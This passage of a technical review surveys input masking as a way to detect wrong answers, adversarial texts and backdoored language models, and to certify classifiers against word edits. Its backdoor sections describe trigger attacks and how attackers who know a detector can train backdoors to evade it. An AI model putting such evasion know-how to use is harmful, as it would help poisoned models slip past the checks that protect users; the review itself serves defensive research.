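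An unlikely word is often harmless. In one example, the model starts a sentence with "At", which has a probability of only 0.25, but "After" and "Now" would lead to the same conclusion. Noise hardly changes that probability. In the same response, the model wrongly calls a football player a "left midfielder". The word "left" has a probability of 0.77 and looks much safer than "At", but noise can lower its probability to 0.70 and raise that of "right", the correct word, from 0.22 to 0.30.

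The method was less useful for factual errors in celebrity biographies. Comparing claims across repeated answers found these errors with AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.887 on three models, while no other method tested exceeded 0.716. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often have little connection to the preceding text, so changing that text does not expose them.

Rewriting the prompt is closer to input masking, since it also changes what the model reads. Song and colleagues call their score Inv-Entropy because it works backwards from answers to questions. They measure how similar the rewritten questions are to one another and how similar the answers are to one another, then combine the two sets of similarities. For each answer, this gives a probability p that its own question produced it. The score is the sum of −p log p over all the questions.

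Suppose a question has five versions. If the answers are all the same, they don't indicate which version produced them, so each p is 0.2 and the score is 1.61. If the answers are completely different, p depends only on how distinct the questions are. With p at 0.3, the score rises to 1.81. Song and colleagues report that their score outperforms existing methods based on meaning. In one comparison using GPT-3.5-Turbo, semantic entropy was a fairly weak baseline, with AUROCs of 0.518 to 0.679 across five sets of questions.

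Arana and colleagues tested repeated sampling by asking four commercial models 130 questions, five times each. The AUROC was 0.643 for GPT-4o, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The GPT-4o result is very uncertain (95% interval 0.514 to 0.768) because the model made few errors.

Their results show how many mistakes a useful score can miss:

| Five answers | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
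|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Not all the same | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement among the five answers is a strong warning. A score that records only whether all five agree would have an AUROC of 0.76 on these pooled results. Accepting only unanimous answers would raise accuracy from 81% overall to 90.5% among those accepted, but 40 of the 101 wrong answers were unanimous and would still be accepted. Masking could expose these mistakes only when they depend on some part of the input.

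### Does masking add anything to a single run?

In Luo and colleagues' results, the benefit of extra runs over using the probability of a single answer depended on the model. On VQAv2, the cropping method scored 0.110 higher than perplexity with InternVL but only 0.008 higher with Qwen, although it generated 32 answers for each question and perplexity needed only one.

The probability from one run also did well on medical images. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight uncertainty scores on 12 models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions about scans, microscope slides and other images. None of the scores involved hiding part of the image. A score based on the probability of the chosen option was among the best at telling wrong answers from right ones on 11 of the 12 models. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 0.720, compared with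 0.657 for agreement among ten sampled answers.

The most accurate model answered only 47% of the questions correctly, and its error detection was worst on the types of image where it made the most mistakes. The option probability was also often poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.559 for MedGemma-4B, a medical model.

Fazla and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty on the original question predicts which right answers will become wrong after the answer options change. They added the option "None of the options is correct" while keeping the right answer in the list. The option probability, measured before the change, predicted the new errors with an AUROC of 0.798 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.773 for GPT-4.1-Mini. When the new option replaced the right answer, the AUROCs were lower, at 0.648 and 0.626.

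Part of what an instability test would find is therefore visible before anyone alters the input. This agrees with Kalita and Singh's proof that an answer can flip only if the gap between the top scores is small enough for the change to close. The evidence is indirect because Fazla and colleagues changed the answer options, whereas masking removes information the model could use. An added option may distract an unsure model, while cropping an image might expose a confident mistake caused by the background.

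Their second change, replacing the right option, gives another reason to compare answers rather than rely on the model's uncertainty to reveal missing evidence. It reduced accuracy by 12 to 33 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match. Marjanović and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they masked words.

The study of attention heads tests more directly whether the masking score adds information beyond the answer's probability and entropy. It predicts the score from those two measures and subtracts the prediction, leaving only what the prediction could not capture. On questions with a passage, this remainder detected errors with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, where the model answered from memory, its AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

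An AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 is small, but the extra information was concentrated among confident answers. The researchers took the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest probability and removed the half of those that were most fragile. They compared this with removing the half that had the highest entropy:

| Questions | Error before removal | After removal by fragility | After removal by entropy |
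|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

The system would answer only a quarter of the questions after this filtering. When the researchers instead added the fragility score to a single formula for all answers, the overall trade-off between errors and abstentions did not improve. The score may therefore be most useful as a second check on answers whose ordinary probability is high enough to accept.

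None of these studies applies the same test to input masking. A tester could do so by grouping labelled answers with similar single-run probabilities, then comparing the error rates of stable and unstable answers within each group. If, among answers with a probability of about 0.9, 4% of the stable ones and 25% of the unstable ones are wrong, masking adds information that the probability does not contain. If the two error rates are equal, masking does not help identify the wrong answers in that group.

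### Cost and model size

The methods need very different numbers of runs:

| Method | Work for each input | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted cropping, Luo and colleagues | 32 generated answers, plus object detection and grouping | 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| *Uncertainty Quantification Based on Block Masking of Test Images* | About 440 classifications of a 224-pixel picture | Convolutional image classifiers |
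| *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* | One generated answer, then 40 runs of the later layers | 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Embedding noise, Wen and colleagues | One generated answer, then 20 scoring runs | 7 to 27 billion parameters |
| Repeated sampling, Arana and colleagues | Five generated answers | Four commercial models |
| Option probability, Fazla and colleagues | One generated answer | 4 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-Mini |

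The number of runs is only a rough guide to the computation required, because a model generates an answer one token at a time but can score all the tokens of an existing answer at once. In Wen and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, generating a response took 12.79 seconds on average, and 20 noisy scoring runs added only 0.90 seconds. The directed version, which needs one forward and one backward pass, added 0.28 seconds but required about 3 GB of extra memory.

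Head masking saves more computation by running the earlier layers once and repeating only the later ones. Even so, whether it is faster than semantic entropy depends on the task. With Qwen3-4B, answering and scoring a CoQA question took 6.35 seconds with head masking and 8.73 with semantic entropy. On SQuAD, head masking was slower, at 2.48 seconds compared with 2.16.

The tester can save compute by scoring the original answer on each masked copy instead of generating a new one, but this requires token probabilities. If they aren't available, the model has to generate a new answer for every copy, and 32 copies of a long reasoning problem could take a lot of compute. In both cases, the copies can't reuse computation from earlier layers, because a mask changes the input to the first layer.

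In these studies, the largest model tested with input masking has 8 billion parameters. Researchers have tested repeated sampling and option probabilities on larger or commercial models, but we can infer little from those results about how such models respond to missing evidence. Error detection also doesn't improve reliably with model size. In Fazla and colleagues' study, the best AUROC rose from 0.657 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.720 for the largest, but fell from 0.578 to 0.562 between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma. A tester who wants to use masking on a much larger model would have to measure how well it detects errors on that model.

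## Can masking expose adversarial and backdoored inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. In an altered review, most of the words still support the right answer, and the wrong label depends on the few that were changed. Hiding a changed word removes the misleading evidence, so the model may return to its original answer.

How often masking changes the answer back depends on how many of the altered words the attack needs. Suppose an attack changed three words and the model errs only when all three are visible. At a mask rate of 30%, all three stay visible in 0.7³, or 34%, of the masked copies, so the answer could change back in the other 66%. If any one of the three is enough to mislead the model, the answer changes back only when all three are masked, which happens in about 3% of copies. Automatic attacks usually stop as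 soon as the label changes, so they tend to alter few more words than they need.

In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the model before anyone uses it, so that it gives a chosen output whenever a trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. A trigger in text can be a single token, a character or a whole sentence (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025, *LLM Security*). A triggered input can look either unusually fragile or unusually stable, depending on the test.

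### Doctored text that looks confident

Most attacks stop once the label changes, so the wrong label is often only slightly more probable than the right one. A detector can catch many attacked texts by flagging low probabilities, without masking anything. Yin and colleagues found that several existing detectors relied on this cue. To remove it, they tested high-confidence attacks, in which the model gives the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 for one dataset). They chose these limits so that the model's average confidence in its predicted label was about the same for doctored and natural texts.

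The ADDMU detector combines two scores. One is the average loss over 100 masked copies of the input, 25 each at mask rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The other is the variance of the model's probabilities over ten runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Because the scores have different scales, ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of clean texts that score at least as high.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 clean texts have a masking score at least as high as a new text's, and 100 have a dropout score at least as high. The p-values are 0.04 and 0.10, and their product is 0.004. Multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a small result even for ordinary texts, so the product can't be used directly as a combined p-value. Fisher's method corrects for this by calculating how often clean texts would give a product of 0.004 or less.

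If the scores are independent on clean text, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first is below k with probability k, and the product is then certain to be below k. If the first has a larger value u, the second must be below k/u. Adding up these chances for every u between k and 1 gives −k ln k, so

> combined p-value = k(1 − ln k)

For k = 0.004, the result is 0.026. Statisticians usually calculate −2 ln k and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives the same answer.

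The two scores probably rise together on clean text, since an ambiguous review can raise both. In that case 0.026 is too low. ADDMU doesn't depend on the exact value, because it uses the product only to rank texts.

Yin and colleagues tested ADDMU on BERT with four attack programs. These are the AUROCs for TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones:

| Texts and type of attack | Ordinary probability | Masking alone | Dropout alone | ADDMU |
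|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews), regular | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.888 |
| SST-2, high-confidence | 0.819 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.880 |
| AGNews (news topics), regular | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.945 | 0.986 |
| AGNews, high-confidence | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.978 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs), regular | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| SNLI, high-confidence | 0.751 | 0.782 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

On regular attacks against film reviews, masking alone does no better than the ordinary probability, and ADDMU adds only 0.008. The extra runs are much more useful against high-confidence attacks. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of natural reviews, the ordinary probability catches 64.0% of regular attacks but only 31.2% of high-confidence ones. ADDMU catches 67.1% and 62.0%. (The paper's ablation results give ADDMU a slightly lower AUROC on the high-confidence reviews, 0.873.)

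Yin and colleagues averaged the dropout score over ten lightly masked versions of each text, so the dropout column does not show the effect of dropout alone.

Masking is weakest on SNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another. On high-confidence attacks, masking alone caught 31.6% and dropout alone caught 60.2%. Combining them caught 53.6%, less than dropout alone, even though the AUROC rose slightly. A likely reason is that hiding one word can change the answer for clean pairs too. For example, "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is awake", but hiding "awake" removes the contradiction.

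### Attacks that change the right answer

Some of the missed attacks were not valid adversarial examples, because they changed the meaning of the original text. One program changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which turns praise into criticism. A model that switches to negative is then correct, and its answer should stay the same when parts of the input are masked.

Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel the altered reviews. For BAE, another program that replaces words, the true label had changed in 59.7% of the SST-2 attacks that ADDMU missed and 13.6% of those it detected. For TextFooler, the figures were 36.0% and 12.9%.

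These shares make a large difference to the detection rate. ADDMU caught 45.9% of the BAE attacks on SST-2. If the relabelled reviews are representative, about 62 of every 100 attacks kept their true label, and ADDMU caught about 40 of those 62. Its detection rate on these valid attacks would be about 65%.

### When a trigger makes the answer too stable

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) disturbs a suspicious image by blending it with other images, then runs the model on each blend. In the main example, a small square in the corner makes a backdoored model read any handwritten digit as a 7. A clean 8 blended with randomly chosen digits gives varied readings because each blend contains parts of two digits, whereas an 8 with the square gives 7 every time because the square is still there.

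STRIP computes the entropy of the model's prediction for each of 100 blended copies of the input, then averages these entropies. An unusually low average suggests that the input is backdoored. Unlike mutual information, this average doesn't measure whether the predictions for different copies agree.

The defender sets the threshold with clean images, so they don't need an example of the trigger. With a threshold meant to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in the tests on small photographs and traffic signs, but it missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. All the models were convolutional networks.

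### When a trigger makes the answer fragile

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces masking-differential prompting, which flags a text if the model's results vary too much when random words are masked. Masking the trigger removes what was causing the model to choose the attacker's label, so its prediction can change sharply.

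The method is designed for classifiers with only a few labelled examples, 16 per class in the main tests. The classifier adds a phrase such as "the movie is ___" to a review and predicts the missing word. The defender runs the classifier on each labelled example and stores the probability it gives each word in the vocabulary. These stored predictions serve as reference points.

The method ranks the reference points by how close their predictions are to the prediction for a new text. It then masks a random word in the text and ranks them again. A rank correlation measures how similar the two rankings are, and the final score is how much this correlation varies across masks. The defender can also tune the added phrase so that predictions for clean texts change less under masking.

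Xi and colleagues tested defenses against five backdoor attacks on each of five datasets, with a threshold meant to reject 5% of clean texts. Their method, masking-differential prompting, missed between 0% and 10.9% of triggered texts. A word-replacing version of STRIP missed between 60.0% and 99.2%, possibly because it had too few examples to choose good replacements. ONION, which looks for words that make a text less natural, missed between 4.1% and 80.6%, though it missed fewer than masking-differential prompting in three of the 25 comparisons.

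The method needs the reference points. When Xi and colleagues instead used the variance of the original label's probability, the method missed between 9.8% and 83.1% of triggered texts. A tester who uses the simple variance score described earlier should therefore not expect the same results.

### What decides the direction

The model's answer to a triggered input is stable while the trigger remains and fragile when masking removes it, so the same input can look safe on one score and suspicious on another. Suppose a 20-word review contains a one-word trigger, and each of 20 copies hides a different word. The model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 in the 19 copies that keep the trigger and 0.02 in the copy that hides it. A clean review, by comparison, might keep its label with a probability of 0.90 in half its copies and 0.80 in the rest.

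| Score | Triggered review | Clean review |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Variance | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| Lowest probability of the original answer | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The triggered review looks safer than the clean one when judged by average loss, so a tester who only looks for high average loss would accept it. The tester could detect it from the variance and the lowest probability.

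The number of masked copies also matters. With five random copies at a mask rate of 10%, a one-word trigger has a 59% chance of staying visible in all of them, and the answer would then look perfectly stable. Gao, Xu and colleagues expect this stability in text because replacing a few random words would usually leave the trigger in place.

Blending can also remove a trigger by accident. In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) tested STRIP on hundreds of backdoored image models with many kinds of trigger. In one example, the trigger was a patch on a traffic sign. Blending the picture with one that was white in the same place washed out the patch, and the model gave the other picture's label. For some triggers placed over the main object, the average entropy was higher than for clean images, whereas STRIP flags inputs with low entropy.

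On traffic signs, STRIP caught an average of only 26.2% of images with fixed triggers, although it had caught every triggered image in the original test with one trigger. Its success depended heavily on the particular backdoor, with a standard deviation of 37.4 percentage points across models. Kiourti and colleagues' own method, which looks for unusually influential parts of the image, caught 99.3% but wrongly flagged 18.7% of clean images.

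A trigger can also stop working while it is still visible. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a model whose trigger worked on seven of ten classes, including birds and cats, but rarely on ships or trucks, so blending an image of a triggered bird with one of a truck may disable the backdoor. They concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

### Finding the trigger in a prompt

Random masks may miss a trigger, but a tester can mask every token in turn. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called UNMASK. Masked diffusion models suit this approach because they can predict a missing token anywhere in the text.

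UNMASK gives the model the prompt followed by 128 masked answer positions. The model predicts a distribution over possible tokens for each position before any of the answer appears. UNMASK then hides one prompt token and measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions at every position. The average of the five largest divergences is that token's masking influence. Averaging over all 128 positions could dilute the effect of a trigger that controls only a short part of the answer.

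High influence alone doesn't imply an attack. In "What is the capital of France?", hiding "France" should change the answer. UNMASK therefore also measures how well the rest of the prompt predicts the hidden token. If c is the token's probability given the other words and m is its probability when the whole prompt is masked, then

> independence = m / (m + c)
>
> suspicion = influence × independence

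Suppose "France" has c = 0.2 and m = 0.001. Its independence is only 0.005, so even an influence of 3 gives a suspicion score of 0.015. An out-of-place trigger might have c = 0.00001 and m = 0.0001, which gives an independence of 0.91. With an influence of 4.5, its suspicion score would be 4.1. UNMASK flags the prompt if any token's suspicion score exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model and backdoor, covering two attack families and four open-weight diffusion models. Each test used the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger, so differences in topic could not help the detector. At a 5% false positive rate, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts on average. The strongest adapted defence, which flags prompts whose tokens are hard to predict from their context, detected 54.8%. UNMASK also identified the right token in more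 than 99% of triggered prompts.

Both parts of the score were necessary. In one setting, influence alone had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing. On another group of backdoors, independence alone detected 66% of triggered prompts, compared with 99% for the full score.

The adapted versions of STRIP and masking-differential prompting did badly, but this is weak evidence against the original methods because the adaptations differed from them. The STRIP version replaced half of each prompt's tokens, so a one-token trigger would disappear from about half the copies. The masking-differential version hid 30% of the tokens and compared predictions directly, without the reference points that Xi and colleagues had found so important.

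UNMASK took 0.09 to 0.95 seconds per prompt. Generating a full answer took 5 to 63 times as long when the model handled one prompt at a time. However, the tester needs access to the model's full predictions, and an ordinary decoder can't directly compute the probability of a hidden word given the text on both sides.

A 5% false positive rate may still be too high where attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, UNMASK would flag about 50 clean prompts for each triggered one. UNMASK could still be useful for choosing prompts to inspect or checking a new model before release. After identifying a trigger, Wang, Lin and colleagues used it to retrain the model, which cut the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1%.

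### When the attacker knows about the test

Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the test being evaluated. An attacker who knows the test can try to make a bad input produce a normal score, so a defender needs detection rates for attacks designed to evade it.

Yin and colleagues showed that ADDMU resists high-confidence attacks that defeat simpler detectors, but left open whether it resists attacks aimed at its own score. High-confidence attacks raise the model's ordinary probability for the wrong answer, but they aren't designed to keep that answer stable under masking or dropout.

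Gao, Xu and colleagues tested STRIP more directly by training a backdoored model to hide the difference in entropy between clean and triggered images. The entropies became similar, but those of clean images rose above 3, far higher than normal, so a defender could notice the problem without having a triggered image. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a later attack that made the entropies nearly identical without raising them abnormally, though the model lost a little accuracy.

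Xi and colleagues argue that masking puts the attacker in a dilemma. An effective trigger must change the prediction a great deal, but a large change is easier to detect. They prove this for a simplified case in which the trigger is one word and the tester hides one word at a time. Suppose hiding the trigger changes the measured result by d, and hiding any other word leaves it unchanged. For a text of n words, the standard deviation across the masked copies is

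> d × √(n − 1) / n

To escape detection, the attacker must keep the standard deviation below the threshold. A single large change, d, has less effect on the standard deviation in a longer text. In a 20-word text, d can be at most 4.6 times the threshold, but in a 100-word text it can be 10 times the threshold, so the dilemma is weaker for long texts. The average text length in the paper's datasets was between 10 and 24 words. The proof also assumes that the model would have given a different label without the trigger.

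Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this trade-off by training a backdoor to have little masking influence. The attack's success rate fell from 82% to 6%, so hiding the trigger from UNMASK largely destroyed the backdoor. They tested only one model and one type of attack, and a different training method might find a better compromise. Using common words such as "please" and "function" as triggers did not help the attacker either, as UNMASK detected all the triggered prompts.

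Triggers made of several words were harder to detect, because hiding one token leaves the rest in place. UNMASK still caught at least 93% of triggered prompts in 10 of 12 tests with phrases of two or three tokens, but only 85% and 61% in the other two. Hiding whole phrases might help, but it would require more masked copies. Small masks also can't remove triggers such as a writing style or a colour filter over an entire photograph.

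A defender can use several mask sizes and check for unusually stable inputs as well as unusually fragile ones. Keeping the random masks secret prevents an attacker from preparing for a particular set, but the attacker can still train against many random sets. Such tests cover only the attacks that someone has thought to try, and ruling out every alteration up to a stated size requires a mathematical proof.

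## Can stability under masking be turned into a guarantee?

Masking can provide a guarantee if the system answers by vote. The system makes many randomly masked copies of the text, has the model label each one, and returns the most common label. This is a form of randomized smoothing. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the same model's answer to the intact text may still flip when an attacker changes one word.

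Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted the idea from Levine and Feizi's method for image pixels. Their version, RanMASK, fine-tunes the classifier on masked texts so it can handle missing words. In their example, an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". The system makes five copies, each with three words visible. The classifier labels three positive, one negative and one neutral, so the answer is positive.

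### The certificate

Suppose a text has h words, each masked copy leaves k of them visible, and an attacker replaces d words. Applying the same mask to the original and attacked texts produces identical copies if the mask hides all d replaced words, so the model must give both copies the same label. The votes can differ only when at least one replaced word is visible.

There are C(h, k) ways to choose the k visible words, and C(h − d, k) of them avoid every changed word. The chance that a changed word is visible is therefore

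> D = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Even if all these copies switched to another label, the original label's share of the vote would fall by at most D. If its share was at least p, the label is safe whenever

> p − D > 1/2

Suppose a 20-word review is copied with 6 words visible in each copy, and at least 95% of copies get the label "positive". With one changed word, D is 6/20, or 0.30. At least 0.65 of the vote remains, so the label is certified against any one replacement. With two changed words, the chance that both are hidden is 14/20 × 13/19, or 0.48, so D is 0.52. Only 0.43 of the vote is then guaranteed, which is too little to certify the label. The label might still survive two changes, because the calculation assumes that every copy showing a changed word switches its label.

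The proof makes no assumptions about the model, the words the attacker picks or what replaces them. It holds even if the attacker knows the mask rate. But the system has to draw the masks after the attacker has chosen a text. Otherwise, the attacker could target words that are visible in most copies.

With three or more classes, this rule is stricter than necessary. The original label also wins if its lead over the runner-up is greater than 2D, since the attack can take at most D from the original label's share and add at most D to the runner-up's. With shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and a D of 0.15, the first rule fails because the original label may keep only 0.45, but the second succeeds because the lead of 0.40 is greater than 0.30.

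### Estimating the share from a sample

A 40-word text with 12 words visible has more than five billion possible masks, so the tester has to estimate the share from a sample. Zeng and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the share at which a vote count at least as high as the one observed would occur only 5% of the time. This value is a lower bound on the true share, with 95% confidence. If 95% of the sampled copies agree, the lower bound is 89.8% with 100 copies, 93.7% with 1,000 and 94.5% with 5,000.

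The sample size matters most in close cases. In the 20-word example, 82 votes out of 100 give a lower bound of about 0.74, which is too low to certify the label against one changed word. With 5,000 copies, the same percentage gives 0.811, which is just enough. Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the label and 5,000 new ones to estimate its share of the votes, so that the choice of label does not inflate the estimate.

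The guarantee is still probabilistic, because for any one text there is up to a 5% chance that the lower bound is too high. The proof also covers a vote over all possible masks, but the system actually votes on a sample of them. If an attack reduced the true share to 0.511, a vote of 1,000 copies would lose its majority about one time in four. The system can reduce this risk by abstaining when the vote is close.

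### Why more masking helps, and what it costs

Hiding more words makes it less likely that a changed word is visible. The table's third column shows how many replacements the rule can certify in a 20-word text if the share stays at 0.95. The last two columns show the accuracy that Zeng and colleagues measured on news topics (AG News) and film reviews (SST-2).

| Mask rate | Visible words | Replacements certified | Accuracy, AG News | Accuracy, SST-2 |
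|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| 70% | 6 | 1 | 94.5% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 2 | 5 | 91.1% | 49.6% |

In practice the share falls below 0.95 as more of the text is masked, because the model becomes less consistent. At a mask rate of 90%, the film review classifier is no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues note that heavy masking usually hides the few words that carry a review's sentiment. The topic of a news story is easier to recover from the remaining words.

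Even a unanimous vote can be certified only if D is below one half. Certifying it against a single replaced word therefore requires hiding more than half the words, and with that much hidden, the model's unfamiliarity with masked text also becomes a concern.

Having a language model fill in the gaps before the vote can recover some accuracy, as in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023). The proof still works if the language model sees only the visible words, because changes to the hidden words then cannot influence what it writes.

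### Why some published certificates are too large

Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK certifies more than half of news stories against five word replacements and more than half of film reviews against two, but both figures are probably too high.

One problem is a shortcut that Zeng and colleagues use to tighten the bound. An attack can only take away votes that the original label had, so they multiply D by β, the chance that the model gives the original label when at least one of the attacked positions is visible. This is valid for the exact β, but β depends on which words the attacker chooses. They replaced β with p because β's average over random positions was close to p, but a real attacker would choose the most important words.

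Suppose a 20-word review contains "superb", and the model labels 98% of copies positive when this word is visible and 65% when it is hidden. With six words visible, p is 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.65, or 0.75. The shortcut gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.52, which is above one half, so it certifies the review. But if an attacker replaces "superb" and the model labels every copy that shows the replacement negative, the positive share falls to 0.70 × 0.65, or 0.46. The plain bound gives 0.75 − 0.30, or 0.45, so it correctly does not certify the review.

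The published procedure also appears to count one word too many. It raises d from zero until the condition fails, then returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed. This would explain why the paper reports one certified word for film reviews at a mask rate of 20%, where a changed word is visible in about 80% of copies. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar process, reports one certified word at a mask rate of only 10%. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG News at a mask rate of 80% in *CERT-ED* and found a median of two certified words, compared with three in the original paper.

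### Insertions and deletions

The certificate above covers only replacements. If an attacker inserts a word at the start of a text, every later word shifts by one position, so the text differs from the original at almost every position.

Huang and colleagues solve this by deleting words instead of masking them. Each word disappears with probability q and leaves no gap, so once the inserted word is gone, the copy looks as if the attacker had never touched the text. If the attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear with probability qʳ, which makes D equal to 1 − qʳ. The label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is greater than 2(1 − qʳ), so the number of edits the method can certify is

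> r = log(1 − lead/2) / log q, rounded down

Huang and colleagues prove that the same number applies to any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. With q = 0.9 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the lead is 0.90 and the formula gives 5.7, so the certificate covers five edits. A unanimous vote would raise this only to six.

They compared the two methods using RoBERTa, with 4,000 copies to estimate each certificate. These are the results at the mask or deletion rate they highlighted for each dataset:

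| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without voting | Masking: accuracy, median certificate | Deletion: accuracy, median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 words | 93.3%, 2 edits |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 words | 88.3%, 2 edits |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 words | 97.8%, 6 edits |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 words | 98.3%, 6 edits |
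| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 words | 92.1%, 8 edits |

Six edits cover far more possible attacks than six replacements, so a deletion certificate is stronger than a replacement certificate of the same size. Deletion was also about three times as fast. It was slightly less accurate on AG News, possibly because masking preserves the length and positions of a short text. The certificates are small for texts of several hundred words, and an attacker who makes ten changes exceeds all of these medians.

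The earlier *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) offers separate guarantees for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, with an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. These guarantees cover only some of the edits an attacker could make. Huang and colleagues calculate that if the attacker may use any edit, Text-CRS cannot guarantee the answer against even one change in texts longer than two words.

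### Guarantees that do not count words

A guarantee can also apply to something other than the number of changed words. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add random noise to the model's hidden layers and mask the words to which its output is most sensitive. Their guarantee comes from the noise. In its simplest form, the answer cannot change if the attack moves the text's vector representation by less than

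> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.4 and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, R is 0.66. This distance doesn't correspond to any fixed number of words, since one replacement may move the vectors a little or a lot. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacked text may lie outside the guaranteed region.

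The method still worked well in practice. When TextFooler attacked a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, accuracy was 0.5% with no defence, 47.0% with the noise-trained model alone, and 73.4% when inputs were also masked at test time. The proof does not explain the size of the gain from masking against this attack.

Universal triggers, short phrases that mislead a model in almost any text, are a harder case for voting. *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attack succeeds whenever any trigger word is visible, so the system must hide the whole trigger in more than half the copies to win the vote. If each word is masked with probability m, a trigger of r words requires mʳ > 0.5, which is the same limit as D < 1/2. The masking probability must therefore be above 50% for a one-word trigger and above 71% for a two-word trigger.

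With ordinary prompts, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.3% to 51.8% as the mask rate rose from 10% to 90%. Lou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find prompts that work better on masked text, then combined the votes of five. At a mask rate of 70%, this kept accuracy at 85.7% and reduced the success rate of an attack called TrojLLM to 50.6%, compared with 85.3% for ordinary random masking and 91.9% with no defence. These success rates are measurements rather than guaranteed limits, and an attack that works about half the time is still a serious threat.

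### Certificates for large language models

Voting needs only the model's answers, so it can be used with commercial models. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, tested it on ChatGPT-3.5. Their method first has a language model shorten the text to its most important words. It then makes 1,000 copies with some words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning, and counts votes only in the largest group. Replacing words this way made the process about 6.8 times faster than having a language model fill in the gaps. The average number of certified replacements also rose:

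| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Filling gaps with a language model | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The proof doesn't fully support these numbers. It requires hidden words to have no influence on the copy, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "rude", the synonym may change from "considerate" to "impolite", so the two copies would no longer be identical.

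Discarding copies can also make a changed word visible in a larger share of the votes. If the word is visible in 30% of all copies and the filter keeps half of them, it could be visible in up to 60% of those that vote. CluCERT also takes RanMASK's shortcut of replacing a worst-case factor with the label's vote share.

Even a sound certificate would count changes to the shortened text. An attacker who changes one word of the original might cause the language model to keep different words, which could count as several changes. The figures are better read as a comparison of how consistent the methods' votes are than as the number of edits the system can withstand.

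Researchers are extending the approach to other systems. *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to search rankings, *SMSR* (2026) to the stored memories of an AI agent, and *CertMoE* (2026) to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Open-ended text is harder to certify because the proof relies on counting answers from a fixed set. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists text generation and instruction following among the behaviours that remain hard to certify end to end.

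### A constant answer can be wrong

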